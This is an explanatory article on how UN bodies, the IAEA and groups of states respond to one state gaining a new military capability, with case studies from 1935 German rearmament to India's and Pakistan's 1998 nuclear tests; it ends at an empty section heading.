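# International statements, nonrecognition and sanctions against a state that gains a military technology alone

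## Which bodies respond to a new military capability, and what they can do

When one state acquires a weapon or technology that could shift the balance of power, other governments often respond through international bodies such as the United Nations, mainly with statements, nonrecognition or sanctions. In a statement, the body appeals to the state, makes demands of it or condemns it, without imposing a material penalty. Nonrecognition is a collective refusal to treat a status or situation as lawful or accepted, even if it exists in fact. Sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance, travel or technology that governments impose on a state, a firm or a person for a political purpose. Most of the experience with these responses comes from nuclear weapons and missiles, and a little from the rearmament of the 1930s. The question of how to respond now also comes up for artificial intelligence,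 since one country might build systems well ahead of everybody else's.

### What counts as a capability gain

A unilateral capability gain occurs when one state acquires, without the agreement of others, a technology that could change the military balance. A country's first nuclear test is the standard example. At that point the country has not attacked anyone or taken any land, which matters in law. Under Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the UN's founding treaty, members give up the threat or use of force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, so invading a country or seizing its territory breaks a rule that nearly every state has accepted. An armed attack also triggers the right of self-defence in Article 51, the last article of Chapter VII, the Charter's part on enforcement. Possessing a new weapon does not in itself break that rule or trigger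 that right. However, a government that brandishes the weapon at a neighbour may well be threatening force, and in a crisis it is harder to distinguish possession from a threat.

The Charter also sets no limit on the number of arms a state may hold and bans no category of weapon. The General Assembly may recommend principles for regulating arms, and the Security Council is responsible for drawing up plans for a system of regulation. A state can mostly build what it likes if it has accepted no limit by treaty and the Council has imposed none on it.

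An ordinary arms purchase differs from a capability gain only in degree. A country that buys another squadron of fighter aircraft gets more of a weapon its neighbours already know and probably own, so the military balance changes little. A purchase could count as a capability gain if the weapon were new enough to the region. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars its non-nuclear members from both buying and building nuclear weapons.

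### The Security Council

The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and no other body in this field can oblige all of them to act.

The Security Council also has lighter instruments. Its president can quickly issue a presidential statement on behalf of all fifteen members, without a vote, once they have agreed on the wording. According to the United Nations' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998), the president issued one on 14 May 1998, the day after India's second round of nuclear tests. A resolution takes a vote, and whether it binds anyone depends largely on its verbs. In the seventeen paragraphs of Resolution 1172, which followed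 those tests and Pakistan's, the Council used verbs such as "condemns", "demands", "urges" and "encourages". It used "decides" only to keep the matter on its agenda.

Before the Council can adopt enforcement measures such as binding penalties, it must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, as the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace* explains. "Threat to the peace" is the useful category for a capability gain, because the Charter does not define it and the Council can find one before any force has been used. In January 1992 the Council's president stated that the proliferation of all weapons of mass destruction constitutes such a threat. That general statement penalises nobody, but it probably makes a later finding against a particular state easier to defend.

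The Council's second step is to choose measures. Under Article 41 it may have members cut economic relations with the target wholly or in part, interrupt rail, sea, air, postal and radio links, or break off diplomatic relations. If it considers such measures inadequate, it may turn to blockade and other military action under Article 42. The drafters foresaw that sanctions would also hurt the states applying them. Article 50 gives a government with special economic problems caused by carrying out the measures a right only to consult the Council about a solution.

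### The veto

Under Article 27, procedural decisions in the Council need any nine votes, and all other decisions need nine votes including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". Any of the five permanent members can therefore veto a non-procedural draft by voting against it. An abstention does not block a draft, as the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* explains, and permanent members have long abstained to let through texts they did not want to support. A United Nations repertory of Council practice lists dozens of decisions adopted this way between April 1946 and the end of 1953.

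The repertory also records how the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China defended the veto in 1945. They argued that an investigation, or even a call on two states to settle a quarrel, might commit the Security Council to further steps and end in enforcement, so the permanent members wanted the veto to apply from the first step. They conceded that no single member could stop the Council from discussing a matter. They also argued that nobody could expect the states with the main responsibility for keeping the peace to act on a decision they had not agreed to.

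A party to a dispute must abstain only from votes on peaceful settlement (under Chapter VI of the Charter and one paragraph on regional bodies), so an accused permanent member can vote on sanctions against itself. Even this narrow duty is rarely invoked. When Russia vetoed a draft resolution on Ukraine in March 2014, no Council member claimed that Russia had to abstain, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*. Australia raised the rule that October, in a general debate on working methods.

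In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, most decisions of substance needed the agreement of every member represented at the meeting, under Article 5 of the *Covenant of the League of Nations* (UN Geneva, 1919). The sponsors of the 1945 UN Charter could therefore say, with some justification, that they were removing the small states' veto while letting the large states keep one they already had. The Security Council's ten elected members can now block a decision only collectively. A decision needs nine votes, including at least four of theirs, so seven of them acting together can stop the five permanent members.

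The League of Nations counted the votes of parties to a dispute in some cases but not others. Article 15 of the Covenant excluded their votes, so Japan's lone vote against made no difference when the Assembly found against it over Manchuria in February 1933. Even the accused state's vote counted under Article 11, which covered most of the disputes that reached the League, according to the governments that sponsored the 1945 San Francisco Conference.

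### The other bodies

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly can discuss anything within the scope of the Charter, but on peace and security it can only make recommendations, which need a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. It must refer any question that needs action to the Security Council, and under Article 12 it should not make recommendations on a dispute the Council is dealing with unless the Council asks. The Assembly is useful in these cases because a large majority can put its view on record when the Council is deadlocked.

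The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based organisation with its own founding statute, provides the facts and sometimes makes the accusation. Much of its work rests on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), commits states without nuclear weapons not to make or acquire them and to accept IAEA checks, known as safeguards, on all their peaceful nuclear material. The nuclear-weapon states, defined as those that built and exploded a device before 1967, promise not to hand weapons over or help others get them. All parties undertake to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

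Article XII of the IAEA Statute requires inspectors to report any breach they find to the Director General, who passes the report to the thirty-five-state Board of Governors. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to remedy it and must report it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* explains that the Board can take these last steps together or one at a time. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted only six cases of non-compliance up to that year.

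In Iran's case, the steps came more than a year apart. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, but reporting the breach to the Council took a separate resolution, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, and the Board passed it only in September 2026. Twenty-three members voted for it and eight abstained. Russia, China and Niger voted against it, diplomats told reporters (Al-Monitor, 2026). The Board decides such questions by a simple majority of those present and voting, so Russia and China could not block the resolution alone. Both are permanent members of the Security Council, where the report goes next, and either can veto sanctions there.

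The IAEA's own penalties are slight. If a state fails to correct a violation within a reasonable time, the Board may suspend technical assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment the state has received. The agency's General Conference may also suspend a persistent violator's membership privileges. A state that relies on its own engineers and uranium would lose little from these penalties.

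The G7, which works outside these institutions, consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was called the G8 while Russia was a member. It has no founding treaty and cannot bind anyone. Its communiqués matter because its members hold a large share of the world's finance and advanced technology, and each can follow up with sanctions under its own law.

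Groups of exporting states, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, agree on lists of sensitive goods and conditions for selling them, which each government applies through its own export licences. In the nuclear field, this practice has a basis in Article III of the NPT, which bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material. The groups work by consensus, so any member can hold up a change to the common rules. Because members cannot force one another to sell, these controls can remain effective even when the Security Council is divided, as long as the target has no supplier outside the group.

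### Two questions that sort the cases

Past cases are easier to understand when sorted by whether the target broke a rule that bound it and whether the target, or a state protecting it, could block action in the body concerned. Each of the four combinations has at least one historical case.

| | No block | Target or protector can block |
|---|---|---|
| **Broke a binding rule** | Germany in 1935, which rearmed beyond the limits of the Treaty of Versailles while its seat at the League stood empty | North Korea, which has violated UN restrictions on its nuclear programme while China and Russia shield it |
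| **Broke no binding rule** | India in 1998, which tested nuclear weapons without ever having joined the NPT | The Soviet Union in 1961, which held a veto and exploded a giant bomb despite an appeal from the General Assembly |

The answer to the first question determines what other states can ask for. If the state has broken a rule it accepted, they can demand that it comply. If no rule applies, they can only appeal to it or press it to take on an obligation, as the Security Council did when it urged India to join the NPT. The answer can also change. Under Article X of the NPT, a party may leave on three months' notice if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Security Council can also create an obligation for a state that has signed nothing, through a binding decision under Chapter VII, but it cannot do this to a permanent member that votes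 no. The two questions are therefore less independent than they appear in the table, because the five permanent members chose nearly all the limits on their own arms.

Permanent members' willingness to block sanctions also changes, and sometimes it is never tested. The UN restrictions on North Korea exist because China and Russia once let them pass. *Sanctions for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (Davenport, 2025) points out that the two have more recently protected it from additional sanctions despite blatant violations. India's entry in the table is the least certain. The Council adopted Resolution 1172 unanimously, but Russia's representative noted that the text contained no sanctions and called the economic sanctions that some states had already imposed unjustified. If the sponsors had included sanctions, India might have turned out to have a protector.

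Germany still had a vote in the League of Nations in 1935, since it had held a permanent seat on the League Council since 1926 and its membership ran until October 1935. But it had given notice of withdrawal in October 1933 and stayed away from then on, according to the notes in the US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*. The unanimity rule counted only the members present, so Germany could not block action against its own plain breach of its obligations. This looks like the most favourable of the four positions for the League. However, Article 16 of the Covenant required members to impose economic sanctions only on a state that resorted to war in disregard of its promises. Raising an army was not war, so the Council could censure Germany but had no sanctions to back the censure.

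## Statements: appeals, demands and condemnation

The censure of Germany in 1935 is an early example of a statement, a response that carries no material penalty. Governments often use statements, partly because the General Assembly can adopt one over the objections of any great power and nobody has to give up trade to support it. It is much harder to tell whether statements achieve anything than to issue them. A state about to test a new weapon usually has strong reasons for doing so and expects some criticism.

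### Grading the verbs

Diplomats choose the verbs in a resolution to show how strong a request or criticism is. Among requests, "appeals" and "invites" are mild, "urges" and "calls upon" are firmer, and "demands" is the strongest. A body criticizing what a state has already done can express concern, regret, deplore or condemn, roughly from mildest to strongest. This ranking is a convention with no legal force, and drafters adjust a verb's strength with adverbs such as "solemnly" and "strongly".

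Two UN General Assembly resolutions from the autumn of 1961, both in *Resolutions Adopted on the Reports of the First Committee* (1961), are examples of milder statements. In the first, dated 27 October, the Assembly "solemnly appeals" to the Soviet Union not to explode a particular bomb. In the second, dated 6 November, after the explosion, it expresses "profound regret" that nuclear tests have resumed and "earnestly urges" the states concerned to refrain from more. The Assembly condemned nobody in either resolution, and the second does not name the Soviet Union. Resolution 1172, on the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998, was much harsher.

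The Assembly can only recommend, so a harsher verb does not make its texts more binding. Sponsors also soften a verb or leave out the target's name to win more votes, so it helps to check what the verb applies to. In 1935 the League Council condemned a class of acts, "any unilateral repudiation of international obligations", but declared more mildly that Germany itself had failed in its duty.

### How a text without penalties could matter

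A statement can make disapproval common knowledge. Each government may already dislike what another state is doing without knowing how many others feel the same or would say so in public. After a recorded vote, they all know, and they know that the others know, which should make it easier for them to act together. But a vote with many abstentions makes it common knowledge that governments are divided, which can make joint action harder.

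A body can also use a statement to set out a norm, a standard of conduct that states are expected to follow even if no treaty requires it. If the norm has any force, the target should at least feel a need to justify itself, and other states should become more reluctant to do the same.

Statements can also work through public opinion, either in the target state or among its allies. Political scientists study this with survey experiments. They show a random group of respondents a report that foreign governments or an international body have criticised or endorsed a policy, show the others the same report without that information, and compare support for the policy in the two groups. In the United States, these experiments and ordinary polls both suggest that people are more likely to support military action when the Security Council has endorsed it. Governments that want such an endorsement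 often make substantial concessions to win all fifteen votes, although nine are enough. One explanation is that the public sees a unanimous vote as a sign that foreign leaders really agree.

This evidence is only indirect for weapons programmes, because endorsing an intervention is different from condemning a test, and research on condemnation has dealt mainly with human rights. Foreign criticism can also make people rally to their own government, especially where that government controls how they hear about it. The evidence provides no good basis for a numerical estimate of how far a UN condemnation would shift opinion about a new weapon.

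A statement may also prepare for later measures by establishing that a breach has occurred, setting a deadline or starting work on penalties. It has done so if a later sanction relies on its text and could not have gone ahead without it.

### German rearmament, 1935

On 16 March 1935 Germany reintroduced conscription and decided to create a military air force, both of which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. France referred the matter to the League Council four days later. The leaders of Britain, France and Italy agreed at Stresa in mid-April to sponsor a resolution together, and the Council adopted it on 17 April. The League of Nations' yearbook, *The League from Year to Year (1935)* (1936), records the vote as unanimous, with Denmark abstaining. A news report from Geneva, *Germany Is Rebuked by League Vote*, lists thirteen votes in favour, including those of the Soviet Union, Poland and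 Turkey.

In the resolution, the Council held that no state can free itself from a treaty, or change its terms, without the consent of the other parties. It added that Germany had gained no rights by acting alone, and that its action must appear to be a threat to European security. Germany faced no penalty, but the Council asked a committee of thirteen states to define economic and financial measures for use against any state that endangered peace in this way in the future.

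The resolution was unanimous, but the neutral members of the Council did not want to be drawn into what they saw as a quarrel between Germany and its former enemies, according to The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1935). Germany rejected the resolution and denied that the governments on the Council had any right to judge it, according to the United Press Association's *Germany's Challenge*. German newspapers all took the same line, but the Nazi government controlled the press, so their coverage is weak evidence of what ordinary Germans thought.

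The common front lasted nine days. On 26 April London announced that German naval experts would soon come for talks, according to the US State Department's *The Anglo-German Naval Agreement, June 18, 1935*. The two governments exchanged notes on 18 June. Under the terms in the Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935), Germany could build a fleet up to 35 per cent of the combined tonnage of the British Commonwealth. It could in principle match the Commonwealth in submarines, but it promised not to exceed 45 per cent of that level without giving notice. One critic in the House of Commons, quoted in Hansard's *Admiralty Office*, said that the agreement quadrupled the naval power Versailles had allowed.

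Britain had co-sponsored a text saying that nobody may change a treaty without the consent of the other parties. Two months later it agreed with Germany alone on a navy that the Treaty of Versailles prohibited. The Foreign Secretary, Samuel Hoare, argued that the agreement left other countries' rights under Versailles untouched, and an MP then put it to him that it condoned the breach (Hansard, 1935). Hoare gave his full defence on 11 July (Hansard, 1935). He said that naval experts considered the agreement safe and that it removed the prospect of a naval race like the one before 1914. He added that France would have a fleet 43 per cent larger than Germany's, when before the war it had been about 30 per cent smaller.

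Hoare had a point that an agreed ceiling might well be better than none if Germany was going to build ships anyway. But the agreement gave Germany British consent to part of its rearmament after it had broken the treaty, which the Council had said could not happen. Winston Churchill, then a backbench MP, regretted in the Commons that Britain had condoned a flagrant breach, according to *Nations' Navies*.

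The committee on future penalties also made little progress. Its lawyers concluded that the Council could recommend economic measures against a state that broke its undertakings, but that members would have no legal duty to carry them out. They could not agree whether the offending state's own vote would block such a recommendation. The economic experts proposed withholding arms first, then "key-products" essential to arms factories but less important to the rest of the economy. They warned that a single large producer outside the scheme could make an embargo useless. The League of Nations noted that, at the end of 1935, the specialists on key products had still not met and the committee had no date for resuming work.

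The League did impose sanctions that November, on Italy, after it invaded Ethiopia. They were based on Article 16 of the Covenant, in force since 1920, so they did not depend on the April resolution. In March 1936 the Soviet foreign minister, Maksim Litvinov, addressed the Council again because German troops had entered the demilitarised Rhineland. He said this was the third time in eighteen months that a Soviet representative had had to speak about a breach of international obligations (Litvinov, 1936, *German Denunciation of the Treaty of Locarno*).

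Germany would almost certainly have rearmed just as fast if the Council had stayed silent, because it had already enacted conscription and lost nothing by ignoring the resolution. It is less clear what Britain could have achieved by being firmer. Refusing the naval agreement would have kept the disapproval intact, but Germany had still not reached the agreement's 35 per cent ceiling when war began in 1939, so shipyard capacity probably limited its navy more than what Britain would agree to.

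### The Soviet 50-megaton bomb, 1961

The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban in Geneva. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that the test series would end with a 50-megaton bomb, more than three thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Eight states proposed an appeal to the Soviet government, which the UN General Assembly adopted as Resolution 1632 (XVI). In its single operative sentence, the Assembly asked the Soviet government not to carry out its plan to explode the bomb in the atmosphere before the end of October.

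The Assembly adopted the appeal on 27 October 1961 by 87 votes to 11, with Mali abstaining and four members not voting (UN General Assembly, *Continuation of suspension of nuclear and thermo-nuclear tests*, 1961). The eleven were the Soviet Union, Ukraine and Byelorussia (which had their own seats), six other communist states in Eastern Europe, Mongolia and Cuba. India, Yugoslavia, Indonesia and Egypt (then the United Arab Republic), all leading non-aligned countries, voted in favour. A vote during the Cold War could hardly have come much closer to making disapproval common knowledge.

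The Soviet Union exploded the bomb three days later. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, was meeting that day, and the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1180th Meeting* (1961) records that the Soviet delegate answered critics by quoting a speech Khrushchev had given on the day of the vote. Khrushchev had called the reaction in the West hysterical and pointed out that the United States had built atomic bombs first and used them on cities. He said that Western rearmament and threats over Germany forced the Soviet Union to improve its weapons. He also assured people worried about fallout that Soviet scientists were doing everything they could to reduce it. He therefore felt some need to justify the tests, but he did not cancel any of them.

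New Zealand's delegate said that the Soviet Union had broken faith by resuming tests, though it had broken no treaty. Several delegations took this as a reason not to rely on appeals at all. In the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1184th Meeting* (1961), held on 2 November, Spain's representative doubted that a government that had just defied a nearly unanimous request would respect another. Turkey's representative argued that a new voluntary pause would create a false sense of security and so weaken the pressure for a treaty. Ireland's representative was more hopeful and thought that the moral force of world opinion was now on the side of the United States and Britain, which had refrained from atmospheric testing. The Assembly still urged another pause on 6 November, but the United States resumed atmospheric tests the following April.

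The appeal cannot have had much chance of stopping this explosion. Khrushchev had announced the test publicly, preparations were complete, and he would have had to back down in the middle of a party congress. The designers had cut the bomb from a possible 100 megatons to about half that, largely to limit fallout, but they did so before the Assembly voted, so the resolution could not have influenced that decision.

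The appeal might still have contributed to the treaty of August 1963, in which the three powers banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, apparently by way of a later Assembly vote. In November 1962, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Assembly recommended that if the nuclear powers had not agreed on a full ban by the new year, they should ban tests in those same three environments and temporarily halt underground tests. The whole text passed by 75 votes to none, with 21 abstentions.

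The United States and Britain had already proposed a treaty with the same scope that August. The ten states of the Soviet bloc voted against the Assembly's paragraph on it in November, but nine months later the Soviet Union accepted a ban in the three environments. Historians usually attribute this shift to the fright of the Cuban missile crisis, the deadlock over inspecting underground tests and the Soviet quarrel with China. Public fear of fallout also pushed governments towards a treaty, and years of UN debate probably helped to keep that fear in the news. The three powers would probably have reached much the same treaty without Resolution 1632. Nobody can say how much the UN debates as a whole added to the pressure from scientific findings about fallout and from protests at home.

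### US missile defence and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1999

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave most of their territory undefended against each other's missiles. They reasoned that a country with missile defences might be tempted to strike first, and that its rival would build more missiles to get through them. By the late 1990s the United States was planning to defend the whole country against small missile attacks, which the treaty did not permit.

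Russia, China and Belarus responded with a draft resolution at the General Assembly that did not name the United States but was clearly aimed at it. Russia's delegate called the draft's purpose "unambiguously constructive", according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The UN General Assembly's *Preservation of and compliance with the Treaty* (1999) called on the parties to comply fully with the treaty and to refrain from deploying such systems.

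In the First Committee vote on 5 November, more states abstained (73) than voted in favour (54), and 4 voted against, according to the United Nations' *Draft Resolution Calling for Compliance with 1972 ABM Treaty Approved* (1999). The full Assembly adopted the text on 1 December by 80 votes to 4, with 68 abstentions. The United Nations (1999) listed the four as Albania, Israel, Micronesia and the United States. A speaker in the plenary called the pattern of voting "rather peculiar", according to the UN General Assembly's *69th plenary meeting* (1999).

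Russia could point out that almost no one had voted with the United States, and the United States could reply that fewer than half of the UN's 188 members had voted with the sponsors. The vote made it common knowledge that many governments did not want to take sides.

The Assembly adopted a similar resolution in November 2000 by 88 votes to 5, with 66 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Preservation of and compliance with the Treaty* (2000). China Daily's *General Assembly adopts resolution on ABM treaty* (2001) reports that a third, in November 2001, received 82 votes in favour. Two weeks later, President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that the treaty required, and the United States left it in June 2002.

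The American withdrawal from the treaty was lawful, which limited what the resolutions could achieve. While the treaty was in force, the sponsors could call on the United States to comply, and it did not deploy a national defence. After it withdrew, the treaty no longer bound it. The United States would also have vetoed any penalties proposed in the Security Council, so the votes could hardly have led to sanctions.

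The best evidence that the resolutions had some influence is President Bill Clinton's decision in September 2000 to leave deployment to his successor. He cited doubts about the technology and the need to win over allies, so allied opinion evidently mattered. But allied ministers could express their doubts directly to Washington, and most of their governments had abstained in the General Assembly, so it is unclear what the vote added. Support in the Assembly hardly changed over the three years, whereas American policy changed when a president who had campaigned for missile defence took office. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the United States would have withdrawn even without the resolutions.

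### French nuclear tests, 1995–96

In May 1995 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to extend it indefinitely. As part of the bargain, they called on the nuclear powers to exercise "utmost restraint" in testing until they had negotiated a comprehensive ban. A month later President Jacques Chirac announced that France would end a three-year pause and carry out up to eight underground tests in French Polynesia. He said France would then stop for good and sign the ban. France exploded the first device on 5 September.

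No treaty in force prohibited France's 1995 nuclear tests, and New Zealand failed to get the International Court of Justice to take up the matter. Most of the pressure came from governments and the public. Pacific governments protested, consumers in several countries boycotted French wine, rioters burned the airport terminal in Tahiti, and polls found that most French people opposed the tests. On 12 December, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 50/70 A by 85 votes to 18, with 43 abstentions. The resolution strongly deplored "all current nuclear testing" and urged that it stop immediately, without naming France or China, which had conducted two tests of its own that year.

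The vote annoyed the French government. Most of France's partners in the European Union had supported the draft in the First Committee in November, and Chirac called off a summit with Italy in response. He is unlikely to have done this if he thought the text was meaningless. Public disapproval from allies seems to have bothered the government more than the wording of the resolution, which was mild and did not mention France.

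France ended the series in January 1996 after six tests. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September and later dismantled its test site. The protests may well be part of the reason two planned tests never took place, but Chirac was already speaking of six tests in the autumn of 1995, before the Assembly's December vote, and French officials said that they had the data they needed.

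China faced far weaker protests than France did, but it also stopped testing, in July 1996, as negotiators were finishing the treaty. Both governments wanted to complete their tests before the ban and then join it. This suggests that the treaty's timetable influenced when testing ended more than any statement did. Without the outcry, France might have carried out one or two more tests and would probably still have stopped by its original deadline of May 1996. It is impossible to separate the Assembly's part in this from that of the boycotts and the opposition at home.

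### Russia's anti-satellite test, 2021

On 15 November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites, Cosmos 1408, with a ground-launched missile. The strike left more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, took shelter in their docked spacecraft. China had destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2007, as had the United States in 2008 and India in 2019. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit and requires states to pay due regard to one another's interests, but it does not prohibit such tests.

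Western governments condemned Russia's test at once. In April 2022 the United States also promised not to conduct destructive tests of this kind. It then took the idea to the UN General Assembly, which adopted Resolution 77/41 on 7 December 2022 by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. The Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment. It did not condemn Russia in the resolution, which probably helps to explain the large majority.

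Support was weakest among the four states that had carried out such a test, whose votes mattered most. Only the United States voted in favour, while Russia and China voted against and India abstained. Dozens of governments have since made the pledge, including all the members of the European Union, but none of them had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile and most had no plans to do so.

No state was reported to have carried out another such test in the two years after the resolution. This is weak evidence that a norm was working, because the tests were already rare, with four in the fifteen years from 2007 to 2021. At that average rate, two years would pass without a test by chance a little more than half the time. It would take about a decade without a test for the evidence to be convincing, and even then the reason might be that Russia and China had no need for another.

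There is better evidence that criticism affects how states test than that it stops them from testing. China's 2007 anti-satellite test, about 850 kilometres up, scattered debris that will stay in orbit for decades, and many governments complained. India hit its target in 2019 at less than 300 kilometres and emphasized that the fragments would soon fall back to Earth. Two years later, Russia hit a target at nearly 500 kilometres. Concern about debris seems to have influenced India's choice of altitude, but it did not stop India from testing, and it had little visible effect on Russia.

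## Nonrecognition: refusing a state the status it claims

Once a state has tested a new weapon, it is too late to urge it not to, but other governments can still refuse to recognize the status it claims. This response, called nonrecognition, comes from the law on conquered territory, where it helps stop a seizure from becoming a legal right. It fits weapons less well because a weapon works whether or not other governments recognize its owner's status.

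### From conquered land to nuclear weapons

In September 1931 Japanese troops began to occupy Manchuria, in north-eastern China. By the end of the year they had destroyed the Chinese government's remaining authority in the south of the region, according to a narrative on ibiblio, an online archive. On 7 January 1932 Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of State, sent identical notes to Japan and China. He wrote that the United States would not accept the situation as legal, or recognise any situation, treaty or agreement brought about by breaching the Pact of Paris, in which Japan and China had renounced war. Lawyers call this policy the Stimson doctrine. Stimson was also protecting American interests, since the text of his note on ibiblio covers American treaty rights in China and the "open door" policy on foreign trade.

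The League of Nations Assembly endorsed the principle of nonrecognition in March 1932. This did not dislodge the Japanese army, and Japan controlled Manchuria through a puppet state until 1945, but it helped keep China's legal claim alive. *The Law of International Responsibility*, a legal handbook, describes the purpose of nonrecognition as defending the law against the "law-creating effect of facts". If every other government quietly accepts a conquest for long enough, the conqueror may gain valid legal title to the land, and a public refusal prevents that.

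In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, included a duty of nonrecognition in its Articles on State Responsibility. Under Article 41(2), no state may recognise as lawful a situation created by a "serious breach", or help to maintain it. A breach is serious only if it is a gross or systematic violation of a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot contract out of, such as the ban on aggression. *Article 41. Particular consequences of a serious breach of an obligation*, the official UN commentary, explains that the duty also rules out acts that merely imply recognition. Its examples include Iraq's annexation of Kuwait in 1990, which no state recognised as lawful and which was later reversed. But states also imposed a trade embargo and fought a war over the annexation, so the case is poor evidence of what nonrecognition can do alone.

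Article 41(2) does not help much with a new weapon, because no generally accepted peremptory norm forbids a state to build one. Nonrecognition also has less practical effect on a weapon than on annexed land. A state that annexes land needs others to accept its title before its passports, contracts and court judgments there will work properly abroad. A nuclear bomb will explode, and will probably deter an enemy, without recognition, so other governments can withhold only a status and the privileges that go with it.

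### The cut-off date in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT recognizes a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (Article IX(3)). Only the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China had done so by then, all of them by the end of 1964. A country that first tested after the cut-off cannot qualify under this definition.

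A state that first tests after the deadline can therefore join the treaty only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so it must give up its weapons first. South Africa gave up its weapons before it joined in 1991. The parties could in theory move the date, but a majority of them would have to approve the amendment, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets its five recognized nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons and buy reactors and uranium abroad without placing all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. Their permanent seats on the Security Council come from the UN Charter, not the treaty, and governments signed the Charter in June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test. But because the same five countries hold both positions, a government might understandably think that a bomb would bring it similar standing.

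### India and Pakistan, May and June 1998

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, calling it peaceful, and did not test again until 1998, when it set off three devices on 11 May and two more on 13 May. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee explained the 1998 tests in a letter to President Bill Clinton, which appears in the Acronym Institute's *Statements by India* (1998). He referred to China, which had attacked India in 1962, and to Pakistan, which he said had become a covert nuclear-weapon state with Chinese help, but did not name either country.

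In the presidential statement of 14 May, the Security Council strongly deplored the tests and appealed to India to join the NPT and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The meeting lasted two minutes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Deplores Nuclear Tests Conducted by India* (1998). India's government called the statement "completely unacceptable" the next day. It complained in the Indian Embassy's *UN Security Council Resolution on India's nuclear tests* (1998) that the Council had never taken notice of the hundreds of tests by other countries, including those of 1995 and 1996. The complaint had merit, since Costa Rica's delegate admitted in June that the Council had not protested against earlier tests "for reasons of global balance", as the United Nations recorded.

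On 27 May Vajpayee told parliament that India was now a nuclear-weapon state and that this was not "a status for others to grant". He also confirmed that India would observe a moratorium on testing and was willing to make it legally binding. Pakistan tested its own nuclear devices on 28 and 30 May. The Council responded to the first of these tests with a second presidential statement, in much the same terms, at a five-minute meeting, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Deplores Nuclear Tests Conducted by Pakistan* (1998).

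Neither presidential statement mentioned nuclear-weapon status. The permanent members addressed it only after India had claimed it. Their foreign ministers met in Geneva on 4 June to agree on a common position. Before the meeting, Cirincione (1998), an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, reported that American officials wanted to convey that the tests had made neither country safer, had brought neither prestige, and would cost both money.

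In their *Joint Communique on Indian and Pakistani Nuclear Tests* (United Nations, 1998), the ministers stated that India and Pakistan did not have the status of nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, "notwithstanding their recent nuclear tests". They wanted every country to join the treaty as it stood. At a press conference that evening, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright explained that amending the treaty for the two countries would signal to every nation that it was free "to test its way into the nuclear club", according to the State Department's transcript, *Powers reject India, Pakistan as nuclear club members* (1998). She added that the United States would insist that no country that disregarded international norms could become a permanent member of the Security Council. India had long wanted a permanent seat.

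Albright said that both countries clearly had a nuclear capability and would keep it for the foreseeable future, and that the aim was to get them to freeze it. Her position was consistent, because a government can accept that a state has nuclear weapons without treating it as entitled to them.

On 6 June the Security Council adopted Resolution 1172, sponsored by Costa Rica, Japan, Slovenia and Sweden. Paragraph 11 of the UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 1172 (1998) on international peace and security* (1998) "recalls" that under the NPT neither India nor Pakistan can have the status of a nuclear-weapon state. The verb is accurate, since the Council was repeating what the treaty already said and took away nothing that either country had held. The paragraph still mattered politically because every member of the Council, including India's old friend Russia and Pakistan's old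 friend China, had now endorsed the refusal.

The speeches that day show why the label mattered to governments. Canada's representative warned that if the number of official nuclear states could rise from five to seven, other countries would want to join them. He also argued that states that flouted the will of the international community had forfeited any claim to a seat on the Council. Sweden's representative said that testing would not improve either country's standing. Gambia's representative was less comfortable, saying that different rules for different states could not be justified.

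### What the two governments answered

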